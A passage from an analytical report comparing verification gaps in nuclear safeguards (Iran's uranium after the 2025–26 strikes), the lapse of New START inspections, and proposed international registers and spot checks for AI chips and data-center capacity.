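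Iran's conduct also complicates Najafi's account. The country adopted a law that explicitly suspended cooperation, and in November 2025 it told the agency that any cooperation depended on a decision by its Supreme National Security Council. In the roughly eight months between the two wars, from 24 June 2025 to 28 February 2026, Iran admitted inspectors to nearly all the undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones. Those visits suggest that it could arrange safe access when it chose to. But the second war showed that Iran's fear of renewed attack was well founded, and inspectors could have been killed if they had been at Natanz when it was attacked.

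Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports a weaker argument from a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry, that the alleged non-compliance stems from the attacks. But the finding of non-compliance behind the resolution dates from 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks began, and concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate on undeclared material and activities at several sites. Only the later dispute about access to the bombed facilities resulted from the attacks.

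It seems fair to divide responsibility by period. The attacks broke the inspectors' record of the uranium, as a strike on a data center could break a record of its chips. Iran's decisions then kept it broken during months when at least part of it could have been repaired. Iran has since used access as a bargaining tool. President Masoud Pezeshkian told Fox News in September 2026 that Iran was willing to accept verification, but as part of a diplomatic agreement. His statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that inspections are physically impossible, though it fits the claim that they cannot resume until the threat ends. The reason does not affect the uranium account, because the stock is unmeasured in either case.

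### How long a new baseline would take

The IAEA says that it could resume its work at short notice, but this does not indicate how long the work would take. Furlong's *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verifying Uranium Stocks*, published by the broadcaster RFE/RL during the diplomacy of June 2026, reports that former officials expect a "heavy slog". They considered the scale, scope and degree of access crucial to the success of inspections.

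The three questions would take very different amounts of time to answer. If the containers are intact and in one place, inspectors could plausibly identify and weigh them in weeks, with laboratory results to follow. Recovering uranium from rubble could take years, and inspectors might have to accept an estimate, as they did for some of South Africa's waste. Ruling out a secret plant would take longest. In South Africa, inspectors needed almost two years to judge the history of one closed enrichment plant with the operator's help. The IAEA did not reach its broader conclusion about the whole country until 2010, eight years after South Africa signed an additional protocol.

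Iran stopped applying its additional protocol in February 2021. The IAEA says that until Iran applies it again, the agency cannot give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Finding all 440.9 kg in the tunnels would greatly reduce the most urgent danger, but inspectors would still have to find out whether anyone had been enriching uranium elsewhere.

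## New START: missile counts after inspections stopped

In the earlier cases, international inspectors checked one country's nuclear material. Under the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), in force from February 2011 to February 2026, the United States and Russia checked each other's long-range nuclear weapons. By the time the treaty expired, neither had inspected the other's bases for almost six years. The United States could probably still count Russia's missiles and bombers fairly well, but it could not tell whether Russia was keeping to the warhead limit.

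The treaty limited each country to a total of 700 deployed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. It also limited each country to 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, deployed or not. A launcher is the silo, truck or submarine tube that holds a missile. Deployed warheads were limited to 1,550. One missile can carry several warheads, but each bomber counted as one warhead because crews don't usually load bombers until they need to.

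### How each side kept count

GAO's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), a review by the U.S. Congress's audit agency, describes a system of declarations and spot checks. Neither the United States nor Russia tried to count every weapon the other had. Twice a year they exchanged data on the number and location of their missiles, launchers and bombers, and on the number of deployed warheads at each base. Between exchanges they notified each other of changes, such as the removal of a missile from its silo.

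Each missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, a kind of serial number, which both sides listed in a shared database. *The New START Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) says that START I, signed in 1991, had used these identifiers only for mobile ICBMs. Inspectors could read the identifiers at a base and compare them with the list for that base. A missile missing from the list would have been a sign of cheating even if the total was correct, and neither country could easily have presented the same missile at two bases. Serial numbers on AI chips could serve a similar purpose. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) considers how inspectors might check accounts of such chips.

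The treaty allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. A team gave 32 hours' notice of its arrival in the country, then had four hours to name the base it wanted to visit. The hosts had to get the team there within 24 hours. At the base, the hosts listed the number of warheads on each missile, and the team chose one missile to check. The hosts covered its warheads to protect the design, so inspectors counted the bumps under the cover. If inspectors found more bumps than declared warheads, the hosts could ask them to use a neutron detector to confirm that the extra object was not nuclear.

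These checks were much better at exposing widespread cheating than at exposing a few extra warheads. If Russia had put undeclared warheads on one missile in ten, ten inspections of randomly chosen missiles would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With undeclared warheads on only one missile in a hundred, the chance would have been less than 10%.

Both countries also watched each other's forces from space. They agreed not to interfere with each other's "national technical means", which are mainly satellites, and not to conceal their forces in ways that would prevent the other country from using satellites to check compliance.

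### Fourteen months without a treaty

START I expired on 5 December 2009, before negotiators had finished its successor. Collina reports in *START Stalls; Talks Continue* that the main unresolved issues concerned verification, especially whether the United States would still receive data from Russian missile flight tests. The day before the treaty expired, the US and Russian presidents promised to continue "in the spirit of the START Treaty" (The White House, *Joint Statement by the President of the United States of America*, 2009). The Washington Times (2009) noted that the promise was not legally binding and that some verification would stop. The United States had already agreed to end its full-time monitoring at a Russian missile plant.

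The 14-month gap before New START took effect probably made the missile count only slightly less reliable. For 15 years, the United States had tracked Russia's mobile missiles as they entered and left the force. By 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service, Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year. At that rate, it could have added at most about a dozen during the gap, or around 2% of the missiles and bombers it had deployed. The same gap in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was building dozens of missiles a year, would have made the count much less certain.

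The two countries exchanged new data in February 2011 and began inspections in early April. Russia declared 1,537 warheads on 521 deployed missiles and bombers. Analysts were surprised that Russia was already below the treaty's limits on both, which it had seven years to meet. START I's counting rules may have contributed to the surprise, because they assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, whatever an individual missile carried. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. The 2011 exchange therefore restored the old baseline for missiles but created a new one for warheads.

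Neither country had to reconstruct what the other had done during the 14 months, because the limits applied to current forces, which each country could declare again and open to inspection. If Russia had built and hidden a missile during the gap, inspectors at declared bases could have missed it. But Russia would also have needed a launcher to fire it, and launchers are harder to hide from satellites.

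### How the monitoring ended

The United States and Russia paused inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19 but continued to exchange data and notifications. When the United States tried to resume inspections in August 2022, Russia refused. Its foreign ministry complained that conditions created "unilateral advantages" for the United States, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States replied that its sanctions over the war in Ukraine did not prevent Russian inspectors from working in the United States, according to the association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. In November, Russia withdrew from a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission a day before it was due to begin. A Russian deputy foreign minister cited the war and a U.S. failure to implement the treaty fully.

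President Vladimir Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), Putin cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to bring about Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications on 28 February but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. As countermeasures, it stopped sharing its own data in March and its notifications in June, and it barred Russian inspectors, so Russia also lost information about U.S. forces.

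Russia had one complaint about the count itself. The United States had converted some submarine launch tubes and B-52 bombers so that they no longer counted under the treaty, and Russia said it could not confirm that the changes were permanent. But Russia had agreed to extend the treaty in 2021 with this dispute unresolved. The timing of Russia's decision to stop, and its complaints about Ukraine, suggest that the wider conflict was the main reason.

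### What U.S. officials could still judge

The State Department reported to Congress on the treaty every year, and its confidence declined in stages. It certified that Russia had complied in 2020, and did so again in the report it issued in 2022, about two years into the pause in inspections. Schneider (2022), a former Pentagon official, objected in *Trust Without Verification* to relying on Russia's own data for so long.

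In January 2023 the State Department declined for the first time to certify Russia's compliance. It thought Russia had probably been under the warhead limit at the end of 2022 and that any excess earlier in the year was not militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. As of July 2023 it saw no significant activity above the limits, but it warned that its confidence "will diminish over time" without verification, as quoted by Defence Blog.

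The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) covers 2024, the first full year with neither inspections nor data. The department had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. It also thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. It did not consider this a threat to U.S. national security.

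Russia's refusal of inspections was itself a violation, so the department could have declined to certify compliance even if it had known the exact number of warheads. Its doubt about the warhead count was a separate finding, which depended partly on how close Russia was to the limit. In September 2021, Russia declared 1,458 warheads, 92 below the limit. A year later, its last declaration was 1,549, one below the limit. With an undercount of 30 warheads, Russia would still have been under the limit in 2021 but over it in 2022.

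### Why the warhead count weakened first

In *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023), the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms-control experts, expected that each side could monitor the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence using satellites and similar means. It expected each side to become less confident over time that the other was keeping to the warhead limit. Russia's past declarations show how far the number of warheads can diverge from the number of delivery systems.

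| Russian declaration | Deployed missiles and bombers | Deployed warheads |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | 528 | 1,643 |
| September 2016 | 508 | 1,796 |
| September 2017 | 503 | 1,561 |
| February 2018 | 527 | 1,444 |
| September 2022 | 540 | 1,549 |

Between September 2016 and September 2017, Russia's deployed missiles and bombers fell by 1%, while its deployed warheads fell by 13%. Over the next five months, its missiles and bombers rose by 24, while its warheads fell by 117. Russia seems to have been replacing old missiles that carried many warheads with new ones that carried fewer, a change that satellites could partly follow. However, crews can add or remove warheads without replacing the missile.

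Missile submarines, silos and bombers are large, and countries need years to build many of them, so an old count stays roughly right for years and satellites can help update it. U.S. intelligence was able to report that China was developing hundreds of new ICBM silos even though China has never joined a treaty like New START. Satellites are less useful for showing what is inside, because a closed silo may look the same with or without a missile, just as a data center's roof does not show how many chips are running.

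Warheads are far smaller than missiles and are hidden inside them once loaded. Russia also often moves nuclear weapons by road and rail in ways that resemble ordinary traffic, according to a study that the GAO cites. The State Department said that without Russia's twice-yearly declarations, it had no treaty baseline for assessing warhead numbers. Without inspections, it could not check how many warheads each missile carried. It had also lost the notifications that showed when a missile went into storage or a submarine's missiles were removed for maintenance, which had helped it track smaller changes in the number of deployed warheads.

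Stored warheads made a large increase possible. In 2022, the Federation of American Scientists' *Amidst Nuclear Saber Rattling, New START Treaty Demonstrates Importance* estimated that the United States had close to 2,000 strategic warheads in storage and Russia about half that many. Adding 1,000 to Russia's last declared total would give about 2,550, nearly two-thirds above the limit, without any new launchers. The storage figures are outside estimates because New START did not cover stored warheads. But loading hundreds of them would require Russia to open many missiles and move warheads at many bases, giving U.S. satellites many chances to detect the work. That probably helps explain why the State Department could rule out a large excess but not a small one.

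The department conceded that uncertainty about the precise number would have remained in 2024 even with inspections, declarations and notifications. But these measures would have given it a declared figure to test, and Russia would have run some risk of exposure if that figure was false.

### What has replaced the treaty

New START allowed one extension of up to five years, and the two countries had used it in 2021. Putin therefore proposed in September 2025 that both sides observe the limits informally for a year after the treaty ended. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a U.S. response to the offer. President Trump called New START a badly negotiated deal that was being "grossly violated" and said he wanted a new treaty, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty’s End Jolts Arms Control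 Debate* (2026). His administration wanted China to join any successor.

Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, instead blamed the treaty's lapse on U.S. readiness to use its spare capacity for deploying nuclear weapons, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026). The United States does have more stored strategic warheads than Russia, but this does not establish why Trump let the treaty lapse.

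On 11 February 2026, Russian officials said they would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. In the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months. Later in February, a State Department official said he knew of no informal understanding, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official: No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ With Russia on Maintaining New START Limits*. Even if both countries are keeping to the limits, neither has declarations or inspections to check the other.

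As of December 2026, the United States and Russia had no replacement treaty and were not negotiating one. In September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that these three countries, France and Britain have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

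The treaty's ban on interfering with satellites has also ended, though both countries can still count launchers from space. According to the Congressional Research Service, some experts have proposed a separate political commitment not to interfere, since the countries could make it without agreeing on the size of either arsenal.

If the two countries agreed to restore the old system, they could probably rebuild a baseline for deployed weapons fairly quickly, as they did in 2011, by exchanging new declarations and beginning spot checks. Inspectors could again count the warheads on selected missiles, but they could not determine whether Russia had briefly exceeded the limit in 2024. A treaty covering stored warheads would be harder to verify because the two countries have never had a shared baseline for them. In 2023, the GAO reported that the more intrusive equipment for verifying warheads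 might need another five to ten years of development.

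## AI chip inventories after a gap in counting

AI chips are specialized processors that companies use in large numbers to train and run AI models. Like missiles, they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. When New START inspections stopped, the United States had a list of Russian missiles that its inspectors had been checking for nine years, but nobody has such a list of AI chips. As of December 2026, no treaty required governments to declare their chips, and no international body counted them. All the international accounting systems described below are proposals. The figures for national stocks are estimates researchers have made from company accounts, customs records and criminal cases.

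### What outsiders know about national stocks

Researchers usually count computing power as well as chips, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. Their common unit is the H100-equivalent. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, bases this unit on how many 8-bit operations a chip performs per second compared with Nvidia's H100. The two counts can differ widely. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

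Estimates of the world total start from sales, which researchers infer from earnings calls, analysts' figures and press reports. Some of these inferences are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimates that two data centers built by Amazon and the AI company Anthropic held 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in January 2026, perhaps half of all those in use, which implies a total of 2.6 million. If the true share was 40%, the total would be 3.25 million, and if it was 60%, about 2.2 million. The estimate of the world's AI chips therefore varies by about a million across that range.

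*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a world total of 20.2 million chips from Epoch AI's ownership data. The unit is probably H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI's smuggling report equates 660,000 H100-equivalents with about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of around 22 million. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that owned them, but it identified the data centers housing only 15%.

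Customs records give a better idea of which country the chips are in. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese share is harder to establish because it includes smuggled chips and chips made in China. Federal Reserve staff treat their figures for Chinese computing capacity as a minimum because they cover only verified systems (Federal Reserve, 2026).

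Epoch AI says that publicly alleged smuggling cases total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That would equal about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made, which implies a legal and domestic stock of about 1.2 million. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the two gives China about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.5 million to 2.8 million from the uncertainty about smuggling alone.

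The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and authorities have uncovered between 10% and 80% of it. If all 300,000 alleged chips were in fact smuggled, the total would be 375,000 at the higher rate and 3 million at the lower one. Epoch AI's range is narrower, partly because it discounts weak allegations and partly because it averages the result with a second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China's gray market and the volume each one sells. About 90% of the alleged chips come from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. If either allegation proved false, the minimum would fall sharply.

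An earlier estimate by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the cumulative figure at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. ChinaTalk built on a 2024 estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the same method, so the agreement between ChinaTalk and Epoch AI is weaker evidence than it would be if their estimates were independent.

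Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz treats the difference as a possible sign of smuggling. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings to identify other likely routes, including purchases by universities. These sources are better evidence that a route exists than of how many chips have moved through it.

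All the smuggling totals stop at the end of 2025, and the stock has changed since. In November 2026, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so this stockpile equals nearly a third of the central estimate for all of China at the end of 2025.

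### Why the first inventory would start uncertain

If governments agreed to count chips, each would presumably begin by declaring what it had, as states do under nuclear safeguards. Inspectors could check whether the declaration was correct by visiting the listed sites, but to check whether it was complete, they would have to compare it with outside estimates. The range above is so wide that a Chinese declaration of either 1.6 million or 2.6 million H100-equivalents would fit it.

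Even an honest government could submit an incomplete list of chips, because it might not know about all of them. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, so dealers there have had no reason to report smuggled chips as contraband. Owners of smuggled chips might also hesitate to register them, because investigators could use a serial number to trace a chip to its original buyer and then to the smuggler.

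Smuggling also distorts the accounts of countries the chips passed through. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but when Nvidia cataloged the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nuclear accountants would call the difference of 50,000 "material unaccounted for". Epoch AI estimates its computing power at 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most of the missing processors seem to be newer models. Some or all may have gone to China, but Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did. Until somebody finds them, one country's import records will overstate its stock, and the records of another country or company will understate theirs.

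A treaty would also need to define which chips count toward each country's total. The H200s in Hong Kong are in Chinese territory but have not cleared mainland customs. Most developers of leading AI models do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia from an American owner, so lists by location, owner and user would each assign those chips to a different country. Inspectors could tell little from a later change in a national total if the parties had not agreed on a definition at the start.

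### How a register would work

Baker, whose 2023 study of arms control also considers AI treaties, sets out the most detailed chip-accounting design. Each advanced AI chip would have a unique identifier. Governments would report each chip's identifier, technical specifications and location to an international organization, and keep the information up to date. They would also report chipmaking machines, since an unreported machine could produce any number of unreported chips.

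Registration would begin at the factory. Inspectors could install instruments on the production machines, track purchases of manufacturing materials and monitor everything that leaves. After that, data-center chips would be allowed only in a factory, a data center, a storage site or a disposal site, or in transit between them for a limited time. This rule would make inspections manageable because any large group of chips found elsewhere would be a violation, regardless of its stated purpose.

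Transfers are the weakest point in existing trade controls. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that it can be diverted at each sale. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposed that sellers notify U.S. authorities of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. Baker would put cameras and GPS devices on shipments and require sites to hold chips for a minimum period after delivery, so that an operator could not answer every request to see a chip by saying it had just been shipped elsewhere.

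Baker suggests that inspectors verify disposal by watching the chips being destroyed or leaving cameras running. A cheaper alternative is to store old chips until they are obsolete. He offers the overall design to show that methods from nuclear arms control could work, not as a recommended policy. He counts at least five layers of defense against large-scale use of chips at undeclared sites. But a government that expelled inspectors could remove several of these layers on the same day, including the cameras, the factory monitoring and the inspections.

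The spot checks in Baker's design come from Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*. Inspectors choose identifiers at random from a site's list, and the operator has to produce those chips. Shavit's scheme uses the register for a more ambitious goal, verifying compliance with rules on large training runs. Chips would keep records that let a verifier check an owner's account of what the chips had computed. This works only if the register covers nearly all the chips, because the verifier would have no records from unregistered ones.

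Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also start with a count. They propose locating the chips once, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring factories, and then keeping that knowledge current with cameras or with security features on the chips. This amounts to continuity of knowledge, although they do not use that term. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, because hidden sites may be hard to find and developers are learning to spread one training run over several locations, so even a group of 5,000 chips could contribute to a large run.

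Later proposals mostly combine the same elements. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found that seven include a register of chip locations. Two verification studies from 2025, by Baker and colleagues and by Harack and colleagues, include such a register and the tracking of new chips from production. Harack's group adds inspections of chip factories, and Baker's adds reports on how owners use their chips.

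The strictest limit is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that locates existing chips, tracks new ones and moves them into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside those facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would rely on supply-chain records, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to find unreported chips. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

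Koopmanschap and Barten group these measures by purpose: stopping misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first if treaties have to cover ever smaller groups of chips. But they point out that if every new chip enters the register, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins. New chips could go unregistered during a monitoring gap, so inspectors would then have to repeat that search, which is the hardest part of the first inventory.

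### Checking locations from a distance

Remote checks could keep part of a register current without inspectors on site. The CSET researchers assessed five ways to check a chip's location, including video inspections and inventory software, and judged only two adequate: physical inspection and a method that times signals between a chip and trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than the timing method in any of them.

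If the servers were outside the country, they could keep sending signals after inspectors had left. The owner could still disconnect the chips, and a chip that does not respond may be broken, unplugged, scrapped or hidden. The timing of a reply shows where a chip is only if that chip sent the reply. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

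No government yet requires location checks on AI chips. In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would make exporters include security features in their chips and report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Those features might include regular location checks, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends combining signal timing with a central register. If the checks were used only for export control, they would cover chips that American companies sell abroad but not those that Huawei makes for the Chinese market.

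### What a random sample can and cannot find

Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are gone. An inspector who picks one entry at random has a 99% chance of picking a chip that is still there. With 300 random entries, the chance that all the chips are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Inspectors can test a register of 100,000 chips by checking 300 entries, provided that they choose the entries themselves and the operator cannot substitute other chips. If they find all 300 chips, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1,000 are missing, but not that none are. If 100 chips were missing, inspectors would have only a 26% chance of detecting the loss with 300 entries, and would need to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Under the draft treaty's limit, 17 missing H100s could be a violation. Detecting a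 loss that small with 95% probability would require checking about 16,000 entries, almost one in six.

Detecting larger losses takes a modest number of checks, even worldwide. If 10,000 chips were missing from a register of 20 million, a random sample of about 4,600 would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Baker made the same calculation for a future with 2.5 billion chips and got 580,000 checks a year, or 58,000 if a violation required 100,000 chips. For comparison, he estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year during inventories.

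If there were also 5,000 chips that nobody had registered, the sample of 300 would give the same result, because the inspectors draw it from the register. Checking all 100,000 entries would not reveal the unregistered chips either.

Inspectors can also work in the opposite direction, picking chips in a server room and looking up their identifiers. Baker calls this an undeclared item inspection. If 5% of the chips in a room were unregistered, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But inspectors can do this only in rooms they enter, so the checks would not reveal 5,000 unregistered chips in a building they did not know about. To find those, they would need evidence of how many chips factories had made and where the chips had gone.

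### Twelve months without updates

A gap in chip accounts would leave much more unknown than a gap of the same length in missile accounts. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. More recently, the computing power of new chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total grows by 2.5 to 3.3 times during a 12-month gap, 60% to 70% of the computing power at the end will come from chips made since the last check. By comparison, Russia could have added about 2% to its deployed missiles and bombers in the 14 months between the two START treaties.

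The following invented example shows what inspectors could reconstruct. A country has 100,000 chips on a verified register when monitoring stops. A year later, the government declares what it says are all the changes, and inspectors return. The last column shows how many chips could be in undeclared hands, given what the inspectors know.

| Entry | Declared | Outside evidence | Chips in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
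| Opening stock | 100,000 | Inspectors' own register | 0 |
| Imports | +120,000 | Foreign makers' shipping lists | 0 |
| Domestic production | +30,000 | Factory could have made 45,000 | up to 15,000 |
| Failed chips swapped for new ones | −5,000, +5,000 | Foreign makers' warranty records | 0 |
| Scrapped | −8,000 | None apart from owners' and recyclers' papers | up to 8,000 |
| Resold abroad | −12,000 | Buyers abroad confirm 9,000 | up to 3,000 |
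| Closing stock | 230,000 | Inspectors' new count | up to 26,000 |

The inspectors find all 230,000 chips, which matches the records. The count would be the same if the factory had made 15,000 extra chips and the owners had kept the 8,000 they claimed to have scrapped. Up to 26,000 chips are in doubt, about 11% of the closing stock. That is within the range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips that Baker assumed a serious violation might need.

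Imports are the easiest entry to rebuild, because the exporter has its own list of serial numbers and no reason to help the importing government hide anything. If the exporter's list has 121,500 numbers and the government declares only 120,000 of them, inspectors can identify the 1,500 undeclared chips by serial number. Warranty returns can be rebuilt in the same way, because the maker records the serial numbers of both the failed chip and its replacement, though it may have no record of a chip that fails after the warranty ends.

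Domestic production is harder to verify, because the factory's records belong to a company under the control of the government that inspectors are checking. Inspectors would have to compare several kinds of records, such as material purchases, machine logs and deliveries, as the IAEA did in South Africa. Purchases from foreign suppliers might set an upper limit on production. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need. If a factory had bought memory for only 33,000 chips, and none was left over from before the gap, it could not have made 45,000. Like the feed limit on an enrichment plant, this limit holds only if inspectors know about every delivery.

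A shredded chip has no readable number, so inspectors would face the same problem with scrapped chips as with Iran's scrapped centrifuge rotors. Baker's suggestion to store old chips would solve this if owners kept storing them during the gap, because returning inspectors could read the numbers. A chip resold abroad should move from one register to another if the buyer's country keeps one; otherwise, the sale looks much like a disappearance. Sales inside the country do not change the total, but they change where each chip should be, so inspectors would have to update the recorded locations before spot checks could be useful.

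The table also assumes that all imports came directly from makers. Makers would list chips that arrived through a third country as sales to that country, and the importing government might not declare them. Inspectors could find some of these chips by asking every buyer in the region to account for its purchases, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed. That inquiry found that 50,000 chips were missing, but not where they had gone.

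### Is nuclear accounting a fair model?

In some ways, chips are easier to account for than nuclear material. A numbered chip is either present or absent, so a chip register should balance exactly, and nobody could pass off 1,000 missing chips as measurement error.

Chip production is also unusually concentrated. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the advanced processors, and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Even if a country refused inspections for a year, its foreign suppliers would still have their records. North Korea, by contrast, had its own natural uranium, reactor and reprocessing plant, so no foreign supplier could say how much plutonium the country had made.

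China is a partial exception because it can make its own chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reported in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power over the past year, at least by rated performance. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to be less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026. But if official Nvidia sales to China stay low, domestic chips could make up most of the inventory inspectors need to reconstruct there, and they would have fewer foreign records to use.

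The nuclear comparison is weaker on ownership and trade. Governments own or license nearly all nuclear plants, and the IAEA applies safeguards at about 700 facilities. AI chips belong to private companies that buy, rent, move and resell them for ordinary commercial reasons and consider the details confidential. Baker argues that inspections could still be affordable because there are only 100 to 1,000 large data centers, while the IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year. But Baker's estimate covers only large sites. With a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, inspectors would also have to deal with universities, small cloud companies and office server rooms.

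Rapid replacement makes the register go out of date quickly, but a missing chip, unlike missing plutonium, becomes less important as faster chips appear. No agreed number of chips corresponds to the IAEA's significant quantity. The draft treaty's figure of 16 chips and Baker's figure of 10,000 differ by a factor of more than 600, and the choice between them largely determines whether 26,000 doubtful chips would count as negligible or serious.

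Chips are in some respects more like centrifuges than like uranium. Chips and centrifuges are both machines that inspectors can count, and both can run in a building that inspectors have never seen. But most countries buy their chips from foreign companies, so a lost record of chip arrivals would be easier to rebuild than Iran's record of the centrifuges it made itself.

Even a complete count of chips would not show whether they had been misused, as nuclear accounting usually can because uranium used in a weapon is missing from the store. If a company uses 10,000 registered chips for a banned training run, all 10,000 are still on their racks afterward, with serial numbers that match the register.

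## Data-center capacity after a gap or an attack

A count of AI chips does not show how much work they can do or have done. A data center's "capacity" can mean the electricity it can draw, in megawatts (MW), the chips installed there, or the computation it delivers, measured as the number of operations its chips carry out over a month or a year. As with chip counts, the available figures are private estimates.

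Four of Epoch AI's estimates for large AI data centers show how far IT power and chips can diverge. IT power is the electricity that reaches the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads.

| Site and owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
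| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

New Carlisle draws the most power, but Colossus 2 has about 36% more computing power. The figures for the Chinese site come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which estimates that the site uses two types of Huawei chip. If that estimate is wrong, the last column is wrong too.

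Data centers deliver less computation than their installed chips could provide. According to Epoch AI, large AI data centers use on average only 60–80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

During a monitoring gap, an owner can change one kind of capacity without changing the others. New chips in old racks can raise computing power while the electricity supply stays the same. A finished hall can stand empty for months until its chips arrive. An owner can also get more computation from the same chips by running them for more hours a day.

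### What outsiders can see

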